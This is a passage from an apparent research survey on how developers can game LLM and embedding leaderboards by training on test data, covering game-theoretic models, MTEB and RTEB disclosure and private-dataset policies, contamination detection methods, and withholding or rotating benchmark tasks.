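Giving every model the same tuning may also fail to remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the test questions, so it does not replace checks for leaked test data.

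Tuning changes what the leaderboard measures. Zhang and colleagues describe the tuned score as a measure of a model's potential, which is useful to someone who plans to adapt the model for a particular job. Someone who will use the model as released may care more about its original score. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

### Dividing effort among several capabilities

Chen and colleagues allow a model to have several underlying capabilities, but each developer still chooses how much effort to put into one benchmark. Their results don't cover a developer who has to divide a budget among datasets.

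*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this division for one developer without rivals. The evaluator sets a weight for each test question. The developer then chooses how much to spend on pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each of which can improve answers to many questions at once. The developer spends where it raises the weighted score most cheaply, so questions with equal weights do not get equal effort. In experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve about half the questions, while more pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%. The best weight for a question therefore depends on how useful the skill is, how easily developers can improve on the question, and how noisy its score is.

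Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model rival developers who each divide their investment among several capabilities, such as mathematics and coding. Each developer wants to maximise its expected win rate against the other models, minus the cost of investment. A small improvement in a capability only slightly raises the chance of winning a comparison, so the reward has no sudden jumps. They prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if the returns on investment diminish quickly enough.

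One of their examples has two developers and two equally weighted capabilities. When Developer 1 invests *x*, it raises the first capability by log(1 + *x*) and the second by a quarter as much. Developer 2 has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, and the chance of winning a comparison follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its stronger capability and nothing in the other. Investing slightly more in the stronger capability would raise a developer's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost, while investing in the weaker one would raise it by only 1/36 per unit. Each developer wins two-thirds of the comparisons on its stronger capability and one-third of those on its rival's, or half overall. They would also have won half if neither had invested, so each has spent 1/18 without gaining on the other. In Chen and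 colleagues' game, by contrast, the competition can settle only at zero effort.

In this model, investment raises capabilities that users may value, so it isn't necessarily wasted. The model doesn't distinguish between real improvement and training for a test, so it can't show whether the final ranking would be misleading.

Raman and colleagues also studied how rivals behave in practice, using LMArena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 points more there, after adjustments for developer, category and date. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model, averaged over categories, fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. These results do not show that leaderboards caused the improvements. But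 a narrower gap usually means overtaking takes less effort, so the condition for a stable leaderboard becomes harder to meet. The narrowing also means a value of *k* calculated from old scores may soon be out of date.

Simulations can include more of the market but require more assumptions. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate six developers competing on up to 13 benchmarks. The developers are unsure which capabilities each benchmark rewards and learn from the difference between their expected and actual scores. Dave and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses for further research, not predictions.

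None of these models has developers compete for a first-place reward by choosing individual datasets, each with its own price. On a small leaderboard, an auditor can check every combination of plans. With a budget of 5 each, the developers of T and A can each choose from 11 sets of datasets within budget, so there are 121 combinations. When first place is worth 6, none of them is an equilibrium.

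## Checking which datasets a model was trained on

An organiser who can't tune every model can still try to find out which datasets each developer used. The easiest way is to ask, and MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, has a scoring system based on the answers. When developers don't answer or might not be honest, outsiders have to look for evidence in the training data or the model's behaviour.

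### Disclosure on the MTEB leaderboard

MTEB ranks models by Borda count, and developers may train on the official training splits of its datasets. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 41-task version 2 of MTEB's English benchmark.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, encourage developers to list the datasets they trained on, and use these lists to calculate a **zero-shot score**:

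*z* = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (all datasets in the benchmark)

One of Chung and colleagues' examples is e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which has a score of 95% on the English benchmark, corresponding to training on two of its 41 tasks. The model performs well across the benchmark, which they take as a sign that it generalizes well to unfamiliar tasks.

Chung and colleagues also plotted models' mean performance on the older English benchmark against their zero-shot scores. The highest-ranking models had been trained on benchmark tasks. They conclude that this training produced the high benchmark performance and that lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar data. The plot alone can't establish this, because the developers who train on the most datasets may also build the best models.

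### Why MTEB stopped hiding models

In January 2025, the collaborator x-tabdeveloping (2025), in *Zero shot*, added the MTEB leaderboard's first filter based on disclosed training data. Its strictest setting showed only models whose developers had disclosed their training data and had used none of the benchmark's datasets. The default setting also showed models with unknown training data, marked with a warning, and a third setting showed all models.

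Another contributor, orionw, objected that displaying models with undisclosed training data "continues to incentivize keeping data hidden". Kenneth Enevoldsen replied that without them most benchmarks would look too empty, and users might move to another leaderboard. He wanted MTEB to remain attractive to commercial developers, many of whom don't publish their training data.

If a developer reported training on, for example, two of the 41 datasets, the leaderboard hid the model by default. If the developer had trained on them but said nothing, the model stayed visible with a warning sign. Users complained that the filter penalised transparency, and Chung and colleagues agreed that it was too restrictive. They replaced it with a more detailed display that keeps these models visible and shows the zero-shot score as context.

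The system still depends on what developers report. MTEB's *adding a model* has a field for training datasets, and *Evaluation with MTEB*, a guide from the widely used software library Sentence Transformers, lists them among the information developers submit. MTEB's software lets users select models that have not trained on particular tasks. Anyone who finds an omission can ask MTEB to correct the model's record, and the correction can specify whether the developer used the training or test split.

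### What a zero-shot score leaves out

The formula gives every dataset equal weight, although some affect the ranking far more than others. In the four-model example, T has to train on D1 to D4 to top a Borda ranking, which would give it a zero-shot score of 20%. On the leaderboard with rivals X, Y and Z, training on D1 alone is enough, so T could take first place with a score of 80%. A score of 95% is good evidence that most of a model's results come from unfamiliar datasets, but it doesn't show that the model would have the same rank without the other 5%.

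An organiser can check this by ranking the leading models again after removing every dataset that any of them trained on. Without D1, Y leads the second leaderboard and T is joint last. This check works only if enough datasets remain, and it doesn't correct for training on one dataset improving scores on similar ones.

The zero-shot score also depends on which datasets the benchmark contains. Enevoldsen and colleagues left MS MARCO and Natural Questions out of the new English benchmark because developers often train on them, which is probably why some small English models did worse on the new version. Training on MS MARCO lowers a model's zero-shot score on the old benchmark but not on the new one, so zero-shot scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

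The formula counts training on a dataset's training split the same as training on its test questions. It doesn't count new data that a developer wrote to resemble a dataset.

### Searching known training data

If a developer publishes the training data, an auditor can search it for test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for searching very large text collections and its use in checking 24 benchmarks. The method takes a 50-character passage starting at each word of a question and calculates the share of these passages that appear in the collection. It classifies the question as clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. For question-answering benchmarks, the method searches only for the questions because answers are often too short to identify, so a dirty result doesn't show that the model trained on the answer.

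Long matches are rarely coincidences, but the results depend heavily on which data the auditor can search. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the full training data of the open model OLMo 2 for problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Of the 219 problems long enough for the test, 77 (35%) shared a 25-word passage with the data. Only 6.8% shared one with DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text. Most of the copies were in data chosen for mathematics, so an auditor who searched only the web text would have missed about four-fifths of them.

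Short matches can also wrongly suggest that a model was trained on a dataset. The phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" appears 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data, mostly as a stock ending that doesn't identify a particular problem. *LastingBench* (2025) points out that paraphrasing weakens any check that relies on matching text. Outsiders can check relatively few models this way because most developers keep their training data private.

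### Testing the model for signs of memorisation

Without the training data, an auditor has to examine the model itself. Many methods use the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a text, on the assumption that they are higher for text it was trained on. Commercial developers may not provide these probabilities.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested 13 such methods on models whose exact training data they knew. They post-trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 in three stages: fine-tuning on about 2.15 million example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. For each stage and each of four types of task, they compared 250 held-out examples with 250 similar examples used in training.

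A method's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen training example a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best method averaged only 0.558. It reached 0.758 on general questions after fine-tuning, but 0.491 on them after reinforcement learning.

One method's AUC fell from 0.927 with 20,000 training examples to 0.517 with a million, so a developer can hide benchmark data among a large amount of other data. However, these experiments imitate ordinary post-training, and a developer who makes many passes through a test set to get near-perfect scores would probably leave stronger signs.

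An auditor can also combine weak evidence from many questions to judge a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that do this:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspect dataset with similar text that the model has definitely not seen. It reports training if the difference is statistically significant, with a threshold of *p* < 0.1.
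- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** generates the comparison text with another language model, for cases where no suitable unseen text exists.
- **CoDeC** adds another example from the same dataset to the prompt. This usually makes a model more confident about an unfamiliar dataset, so a frequent drop in confidence suggests that the dataset is familiar.

Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures. LLM Dataset Inference did best when suitable comparison text was available, with 28 of 32 results correct on the Pythia models. To generate a realistic comparison, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs much more text than most benchmarks contain.

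The results for OLMo 2 show how an auditor could wrongly accuse a developer. Its developers had trained on the training split of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. LLM Dataset Inference reported training on all three training splits for each of three model sizes, so six of its nine positive results were false. This is probably because the method used each benchmark's test split as the unseen text, and training and test splits can differ in style or difficulty. CoDeC's problem was that it often gave a benchmark's training and test splits similar scores, and it reported training on GSM8K's test split for two of the three models.

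Missed cases were also common. Zarzecki and colleagues used LLM Dataset Inference to check whether seven medical models had been trained on the training splits of two medical exams. It detected four of the 14 cases and raised no false alarms on the test splits. The researchers conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace disclosure of training data.

Another approach is to give the model the beginning of a test question and check whether it can supply the rest. Anand cites Mingqi Wu and colleagues, who gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of them exactly, but almost none of the problems published after its training.

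To measure false alarms, Anand tested seven models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. The 2026 problems were newer than all the models. When the models received 40% or 60% of a problem, none completed the rest exactly. When they received 80%, they completed 8.6% exactly overall and 6.2% on the 2026 problems. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess from what comes before. Anand therefore recommends giving at most 60% of a problem and withholding at least 15 words.

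Comparing a model with others also helps to distinguish text it memorized from text it could guess. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely reproduced the missing text for 22.6% of problems and Olmo 3 for 8.0%. After Anand excluded completions that models from other families came close to producing, the figures fell to 11.4% and 1.6%.

The completion test can miss contamination that a model inherits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training that model further, completed only 2.6%. The newer model may have kept some of the benefit of the earlier training without being able to recite most of the questions, though Anand's results don't prove this.

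The method also looks for memorised questions, but the developer may not have trained the model to produce questions. Zhang and colleagues explain in *WildTrace* that fine-tuning usually trains a model to generate the answer and uses the question only as context. A model trained this way could learn the answers to a whole test set and still be unable to complete the questions.

Because the results depend so much on the set-up, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors record what they counted as contamination, what access they had, how they calibrated the method and its false positive rate. It also recommends recording how long before the end of the model's training the benchmark appeared.

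### Comparing scores on new questions

An auditor can write new questions similar to those in a benchmark and compare the model's scores on the two sets. This requires no access to the training data or the model's probabilities. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model memorised the old ones, but the new questions may also be harder.

To allow for difficulty, evaluators can check whether other models' scores drop by the same amount. ConStat, a method by Jasper Dekoninck, Mark Niklas Müller and Martin Vechev, similarly compares a model's performance with that of reference models on reference benchmarks. The comparison can fail if the other models have also memorised the old questions.

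Luke Merrick, a developer of the Arctic Embed models, gave an informal example in the discussion of x-tabdeveloping's filter. His team had found that several competitive models did much worse on CLEF, a little-known benchmark that those models' developers had not used for training. This evidence is only suggestive, because Merrick's models compete with the others and the benchmarks may differ in other ways.

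The error rate depends partly on the number of new questions. The AIME set that Anand used has 30 problems a year. A model that would solve 70% of such problems in the long run could easily score between 55% and 85% on a single year's set. New questions also may not be entirely new. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition.

The greatest weakness of comparing scores on old and new questions is that some training raises both equally. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, scores rose equally on both halves, so an auditor using the unseen half as new questions would have found nothing suspicious. The comparison would have worked on MBPP, where training on exact copies mainly raised the score on the half the model had seen.

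### Why training on the test task is harder to establish

A test set is a fixed list of questions, so a developer either trained on it or didn't, even if an auditor can't find out which. But training on the test task is a matter of degree. Ordinary textbooks contain arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K, and there is no clear boundary between a general collection of such problems and one chosen to raise a GSM8K score.

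Data made for training can also have a less obvious connection to a benchmark. *ThunderSync* (2026) discusses SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks for training AI agents. Its tasks and those in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified come from different software projects, so a search for shared projects finds none. But SWE-smith's developers used a problem description from SWE-bench Verified as a style example when they generated tasks. An auditor can learn this from the SWE-smith paper, but would struggle to infer it from the tasks.

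*ThunderSync* proposes comparing task identifiers, projects, instructions, solutions and tests, then inspecting the history of any task that might be a paraphrase or later version of a benchmark task. If an auditor confirms that one task came from the benchmark, every task from the same source must be removed. These checks cover the data for only one stage of training, so they can't rule out that the model encountered the benchmark earlier.

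Behavioural tests provide only indirect evidence. For example, changing the question format led Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues to suspect that models had been trained on multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on a task and sees unusually little improvement might also suspect earlier training for that task. But the model may be good at the task without such training, and neither test identifies which data the developer used.

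### Are larger sets easier to detect?

The more datasets a developer trains on, the more opportunities an auditor has to detect the training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a typical model has to train on 13 of the 24 tasks to reach the top when models are ranked by arithmetic mean, and on 22 when they are ranked by mean win rate. If an auditor has an independent chance *p* of detecting training on each task, the chance of detecting it on at least one of *k* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

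| Chance of discovering each dataset | 13 datasets | 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 20% |
| 5% | 49% | 68% |
| 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 30% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

If the auditor has a 10% chance of detecting training on each dataset, it would catch a developer who trained on 13 datasets 75% of the time and one who trained on 22 datasets 90% of the time. The extra protection from mean win rate is greatest when detection is moderately difficult. If detection is very easy, the auditor will probably catch both developers.

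This calculation leaves out false alarms, which also accumulate. With a threshold of *p* < 0.1, a well-calibrated test wrongly flags an unused dataset 10% of the time. An auditor who runs independent tests on all 24 tasks would flag at least one for 92% of developers who used none of the datasets, so a single flag isn't enough to show that a developer trained on any of them.

The auditor could instead require several flags. Suppose the test flags 30% of the datasets that a developer used, which is close to the 4 in 14 for the medical models, and 10% of the others. If the auditor accuses only developers with at least six flags, the results would be:

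| Tasks the developer trained on | Chance of an accusation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 22 | 72% |

Requiring more datasets now makes a larger difference, but more than a quarter of the developers who used 22 tasks would still escape.

Both tables assume independence, which is especially doubtful here because the BIG-Bench Hard tasks come from one public collection, and an auditor may find them all together. A method can also fail on every dataset at once, since mixing the tasks into millions of other examples makes them all harder to detect, and further training may hide them all. With a fixed amount of computing time, a developer who trains on more datasets will also make fewer passes through each, which lowers the chance of detecting any particular one.

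If the auditor discovers either every dataset or none, training on 22 datasets is no riskier than training on 13. Assuming that each discovery is independent is more realistic when the datasets have different owners and formats, and when auditors check them using different kinds of evidence.

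## Withholding and changing the datasets

An organiser who can't reliably detect benchmark-specific training can still make it harder to plan. Every calculation of *k* so far assumes that the developer knows which datasets will count and can train on any of them. The organiser can limit that knowledge by keeping datasets private, drawing them at random or replacing them between rounds.

### How many datasets to hide

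In the four-model example, T needs a total gain of 1.05 to top the leaderboard under the arithmetic mean, and the five datasets together offer 2.45. If the organiser hides some of them so well that the developer can't even train on similar data, T can still reach the top as long as the public datasets offer at least 1.05. To prevent this, the organiser must hide datasets that together offer more than 1.40. Even D3 and D5 together offer only 1.30, and no other pair offers enough, so the organiser must hide at least three datasets, including D5.

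Hiding works much better against a developer with a limited budget. The only sufficient set that costs 5 or less is D1, D2 and D4, so the organiser could stop this developer by hiding any one of those three. Hiding D5 would have no effect, since the developer can't afford it.

A random draw from known datasets is a weaker defence. If the organiser draws three of the five datasets after training has ended and averages the scores on them, a developer who trained on D1, D2 and D4 still takes first place in seven of the ten possible draws.

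### Fixed sets and random draws

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), study withholding as a game between one evaluator and one developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, with more weight on tasks that people meet more often. Neither side knows all of these tasks. The evaluator may have no test for some languages, for example, while the developer may have safety tests of its own. The game has three steps:

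1. The evaluator announces how it will score the model and whether it will use a fixed set of tasks or draw them at random.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator runs the test and publishes the score, which is the developer's payoff.

Suppose that four tasks matter equally and each depends on a different skill. A model's score on each task equals its level of that skill, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 1, so a model at the limit can improve one skill only by giving up some of another. The evaluator has tests for only the first two tasks. The developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks each task is to appear:

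| Expected chance of each task | Best skill levels | Average over all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.35 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 0.69, 0.69, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 25% each | 0.50 each | 0.50 |

If the evaluator publishes its two tests as a fixed set, the developer ignores the other two tasks, because improving on them can't raise the score. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed set can't guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out some tasks. Any model that doesn't maximise the published score could still be the best choice overall if an omitted task is important enough, and the published scores can't rule this out. This is a worst-case result, and narrow training may do little harm if the omitted tasks depend on the same skills as the published ones.

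Under the random alternative, the evaluator draws one of its tasks and publishes only that score. A developer who thinks all four tasks are equally likely prepares for all of them, although the evaluator can test only two. Withholding works here because the developer overestimates how many tasks the evaluator has.

### Why the developer's beliefs matter

Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from a single random draw is at most:

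4 × *B* × (distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance)

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions identical. For a developer who expects chances of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the distance is 0.30. The loss is only 0.07, but the bound is 1.2, which exceeds the range of possible scores. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the developer's beliefs are close to the truth.

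Drawing tasks at random does not improve those beliefs unless the developer is also unsure which tasks the evaluator has. If the developer knows exactly which tasks those are, the expected score from one random draw equals the average over all of them, so a developer who wants the highest expected score trains just as narrowly as before. An evaluator known to test only a few skills may therefore get little benefit from drawing tasks in secret. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that developers' beliefs are not always measurable.

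The argument also depends on the developer wanting a high score rather than first place. A noisy score can give a weak model a chance of winning with little training. In the four-model example, training T on D1 alone costs 1 and doesn't put T first when all five datasets count. If the organiser draws just one dataset, the same training gives T a 20% chance of first place.

Organisers can also publish the datasets but hide their weights. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe an economic model by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer in which an employer announces two possible weightings and later picks one at random. This can work better than any transparent scheme when workers dislike risk and know more than the employer about their own strengths. But T's developer could still find a plan that works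 under two weightings. Training on D1, D2 and D4 succeeds both with equal weights and with the weights from the earlier example, where D5 counts for only 5%. Training on D3 and D5 succeeds with equal weights but fails with the others.

### Steadier scores reveal more

A score based on one task is too noisy for most leaderboards. Averaging scores over *d* tasks divides the variance by about *d*, so if single-task scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over nine tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.1. But in the repeated version of Truong and colleagues' game, the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to test.

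They assume that the developer starts with correct beliefs about all *N* tasks and updates them after each round. After *t* rounds, the tasks it has seen make up this share of its new beliefs:

*dt* / (*dt* + *N*)

With 400 tasks in total, the shares are:

| Tasks per round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 11% | 33% |
| 8 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 32 | 44% | 80% | 94% |

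The loss to society is at most 4*B* times this share. Once the developer has seen about 133 tasks, the share passes 25% and this limit exceeds the largest possible loss. The theorem then no longer guarantees anything, but it doesn't prove that the loss will become that large.

The evaluator can offset the leak by adding neglected tasks. In the model, it finds one neglected area per round and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks in and around it. It is more likely to notice larger gaps. Real evaluators could find such gaps from users' reports of failures or by reviewing which languages and kinds of reasoning their tests cover. If ρ is 10%, the original bias halves in about seven rounds. What the developer learned in earlier rounds also becomes less useful. Some bias remains because the corrections are imprecise.

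Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind stops the developer from relying on memorised answers, but the developer can still train for that kind of question.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested these predictions with a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They started with the answers of 48 AI test takers to 13,542 questions and used a statistical model to reduce the pattern of right and wrong answers to eight skills. The simulation had 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of them, which depended on only four of the skills. The developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight.

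In a single round, publishing more of the 90 tasks could not make up for the four missing skills. Withholding the tasks worked better when the developer knew about more skills and had more practice tasks of its own. A developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society.

The researchers then ran the game for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss grew over time, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With a correction rate of 10% or 20%, it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was many tasks per round and slow correction, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

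The losses from leakage were small. In the round-by-round results they were at most about 0.006, on a scale where performance in the one-round game ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55. The paper's map of total losses over 200 rounds implies averages several times higher in the worst settings, but still only a few hundredths per round.

Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which minimises the variance of the score plus the long-run loss from leakage. It did not match the simulation well:

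| Correction rate | Best number by formula | Best number in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 3 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 34 |

At the 10% rate, many other numbers did almost as well as 34, so the error matters less there. A larger problem is that the calculation used a standard deviation of about 1.41, whereas scores between 0 and 1 can't have one above 0.5. With 0.5, the formula would give about 1 and 3 tasks. It also gives variance and leakage equal weight, which the organiser would have to justify. The formula is therefore a poor basis for setting the size of a real test.

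A simulation like this can show whether the predictions follow from the assumptions and which settings matter most. The experiment involved no language model, and the simulated developer trains more broadly when tests are private by design, so the results aren't evidence that real developers do the same. The fixed capacity also guarantees that narrow training comes at the expense of other skills. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with common tuning suggest that real skills often improve together, in which case a narrow test would do less harm.

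### RTEB's private datasets

The maintainers of the MTEB leaderboard have tried withholding datasets. In October 2025, they launched RTEB, a benchmark for retrieval, the task of finding documents relevant to a query. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 open datasets and 13 private ones, covering law, finance, healthcare, programming and general topics. Anyone can download the open datasets, but the maintainers evaluate models on the private ones themselves and publish only a description, some statistics and a few examples of each. The post suggests that a large drop in a model's score from the open to the private datasets is a sign of overfitting.

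Some of RTEB's private datasets were drawn from existing ones, according to their descriptions. One finance dataset came from TAT-QA, a collection of questions, and a Japanese programming dataset was a subset of CoNaLa. A developer could have trained on these sources without seeing RTEB's versions.

The two averages also proved hard to interpret. Octen, a developer of embedding models, the kind that MTEB ranks, published these scores when its own model led the leaderboard:

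| Model | Public average | Private average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.795 | 0.816 | +0.020 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.743 | 0.828 | +0.084 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.722 | 0.808 | +0.086 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.731 | 0.784 | +0.053 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.509 | 0.709 | +0.200 |

Every model in Octen's full list with both a public and a private average scored higher on the private datasets, which were probably easier. Checking only whether a model's score drops on the private datasets is therefore too simple a test, and an auditor has to compare the difference between each model's two averages with the differences for other models.

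Octen presents its small difference as evidence that its model generalises well. But Octen made the model by fine-tuning Qwen3-Embedding-8B on synthetic data covering RTEB's four specialist fields and all 20 of its languages. Fine-tuning raised the original model's public average by 0.064 and its private average by 0.032. The private gain is good evidence of some real improvement, because Octen says it could not see those datasets. The public gain may be twice as large because the training data suited the public datasets better, although the private ones also left less room for improvement.

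### Why MTEB removed the private scores

Octen complained in issue 3902 on MTEB's GitHub page that some participants had access to the private datasets. It argued that this access could give them an advantage even if they didn't intend it, and that some models ranked where they did mainly because of their scores on the private datasets. Octen, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, said that core members of MTEB acknowledged the structural advantage and that someone proposed a multi-party oversight committee.

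At the launch, the maintainers promised not to publish models trained on the private datasets and to test on them only through public channels. This promise rules out direct training, but someone who has seen the questions can still choose similar training data or favour a model design that suits the questions.

MTEB then removed the private average from the RTEB leaderboard and began calculating the Borda ranking from the public datasets alone, which developers could download and train on. The code for this change describes the removal as temporary and cites issue 3902, which links it to the complaint about unequal access. The change probably came after January 12, 2026, because a model card from Octen still gave a private score for that date. On November 30, 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still carried the notice of temporary removal, but also invited developers to submit results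 on private tasks.

### Who can see the private data?

Unequal access can make a private benchmark less fair than a public one. On a public benchmark, every developer can train on the same questions. If only one developer has seen a private benchmark's questions, its rivals can't match that advantage, and outsiders can't easily detect it.

Similar problems arise when test data comes from users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the top two providers each received about a fifth of the data from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now LMArena). One provider privately tested 27 versions of a model before releasing one that took second place.

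An evaluator can also leak questions by testing a commercial model through its developer's servers, because the developer could record them. Navital Labs, which sells private evaluations, keeps 181 private tasks alongside the 321 public tasks in *Navital Gym* (2026). It runs the private tasks only on its own computers and doesn't send them to free hosted services, but it calls this a practice, not a technical guarantee.

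Selling evaluations creates another conflict of interest, because the evaluator may have a reason to favour paying clients. In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They cite the SAT, the American university admissions test, as an example, as well as face recognition tests run by NIST, a US government agency that withholds its test data from all participants. A neutral evaluator removes one reason for bias, but model developers still have to trust it to handle the data properly.

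### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

Only people with access to a private dataset can repeat a test on it. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), for example, reports RTEB results for 16 open datasets only. The MTEB maintainer Kenneth Enevoldsen had to run the tests for stephantul's *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, which compares four small embedding models.

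Two multilingual models with similar public scores differed more on RTEB's private datasets, where they scored 36.6 and 43.7. Their averages were almost identical on MTEB (47.23 and 47.24) and similar on RTEB's public datasets (23.2 and 24.5). Without the private questions, it is hard for outsiders to find out what caused the larger difference.

Someone choosing a model for a particular job can avoid the problem by testing on their own data. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models*, Tom Aarsen, one of RTEB's creators, calls this the ideal but notes that not everyone has suitable data ready.

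### The cost of new tasks

Withholding and correcting datasets both require a supply of new tasks, and adding tasks to a leaderboard is slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. The work of adding benchmarks limits the supply, because an organiser has to check each one, connect it to the testing software and run it on every model in the ranking.

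Automatic methods can reduce the work of changing datasets. Navital Labs has programs that generate new tasks for five of its six task sets. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrites the queries in existing retrieval datasets but leaves the documents unchanged, because rewriting them too would greatly increase the running time. These methods make memorised questions less useful, but they protect much less against training on the test task. For instance, new questions of the same kind would not have removed the gain that Spiesberger and colleagues produced on MuSR, because the gain extended to questions the model had not seen.

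An organiser who can add only a few new kinds of task should choose carefully which datasets to replace. After training on D1, D2 and D4, T leads A by only 0.10 in total score. Suppose the organiser replaces one dataset with an unfamiliar one on which T trails A by as much as it did on the old one before training. T loses first place if the replaced dataset is D1, D2 or D4, but keeps it if the replaced dataset is D3 or D5.
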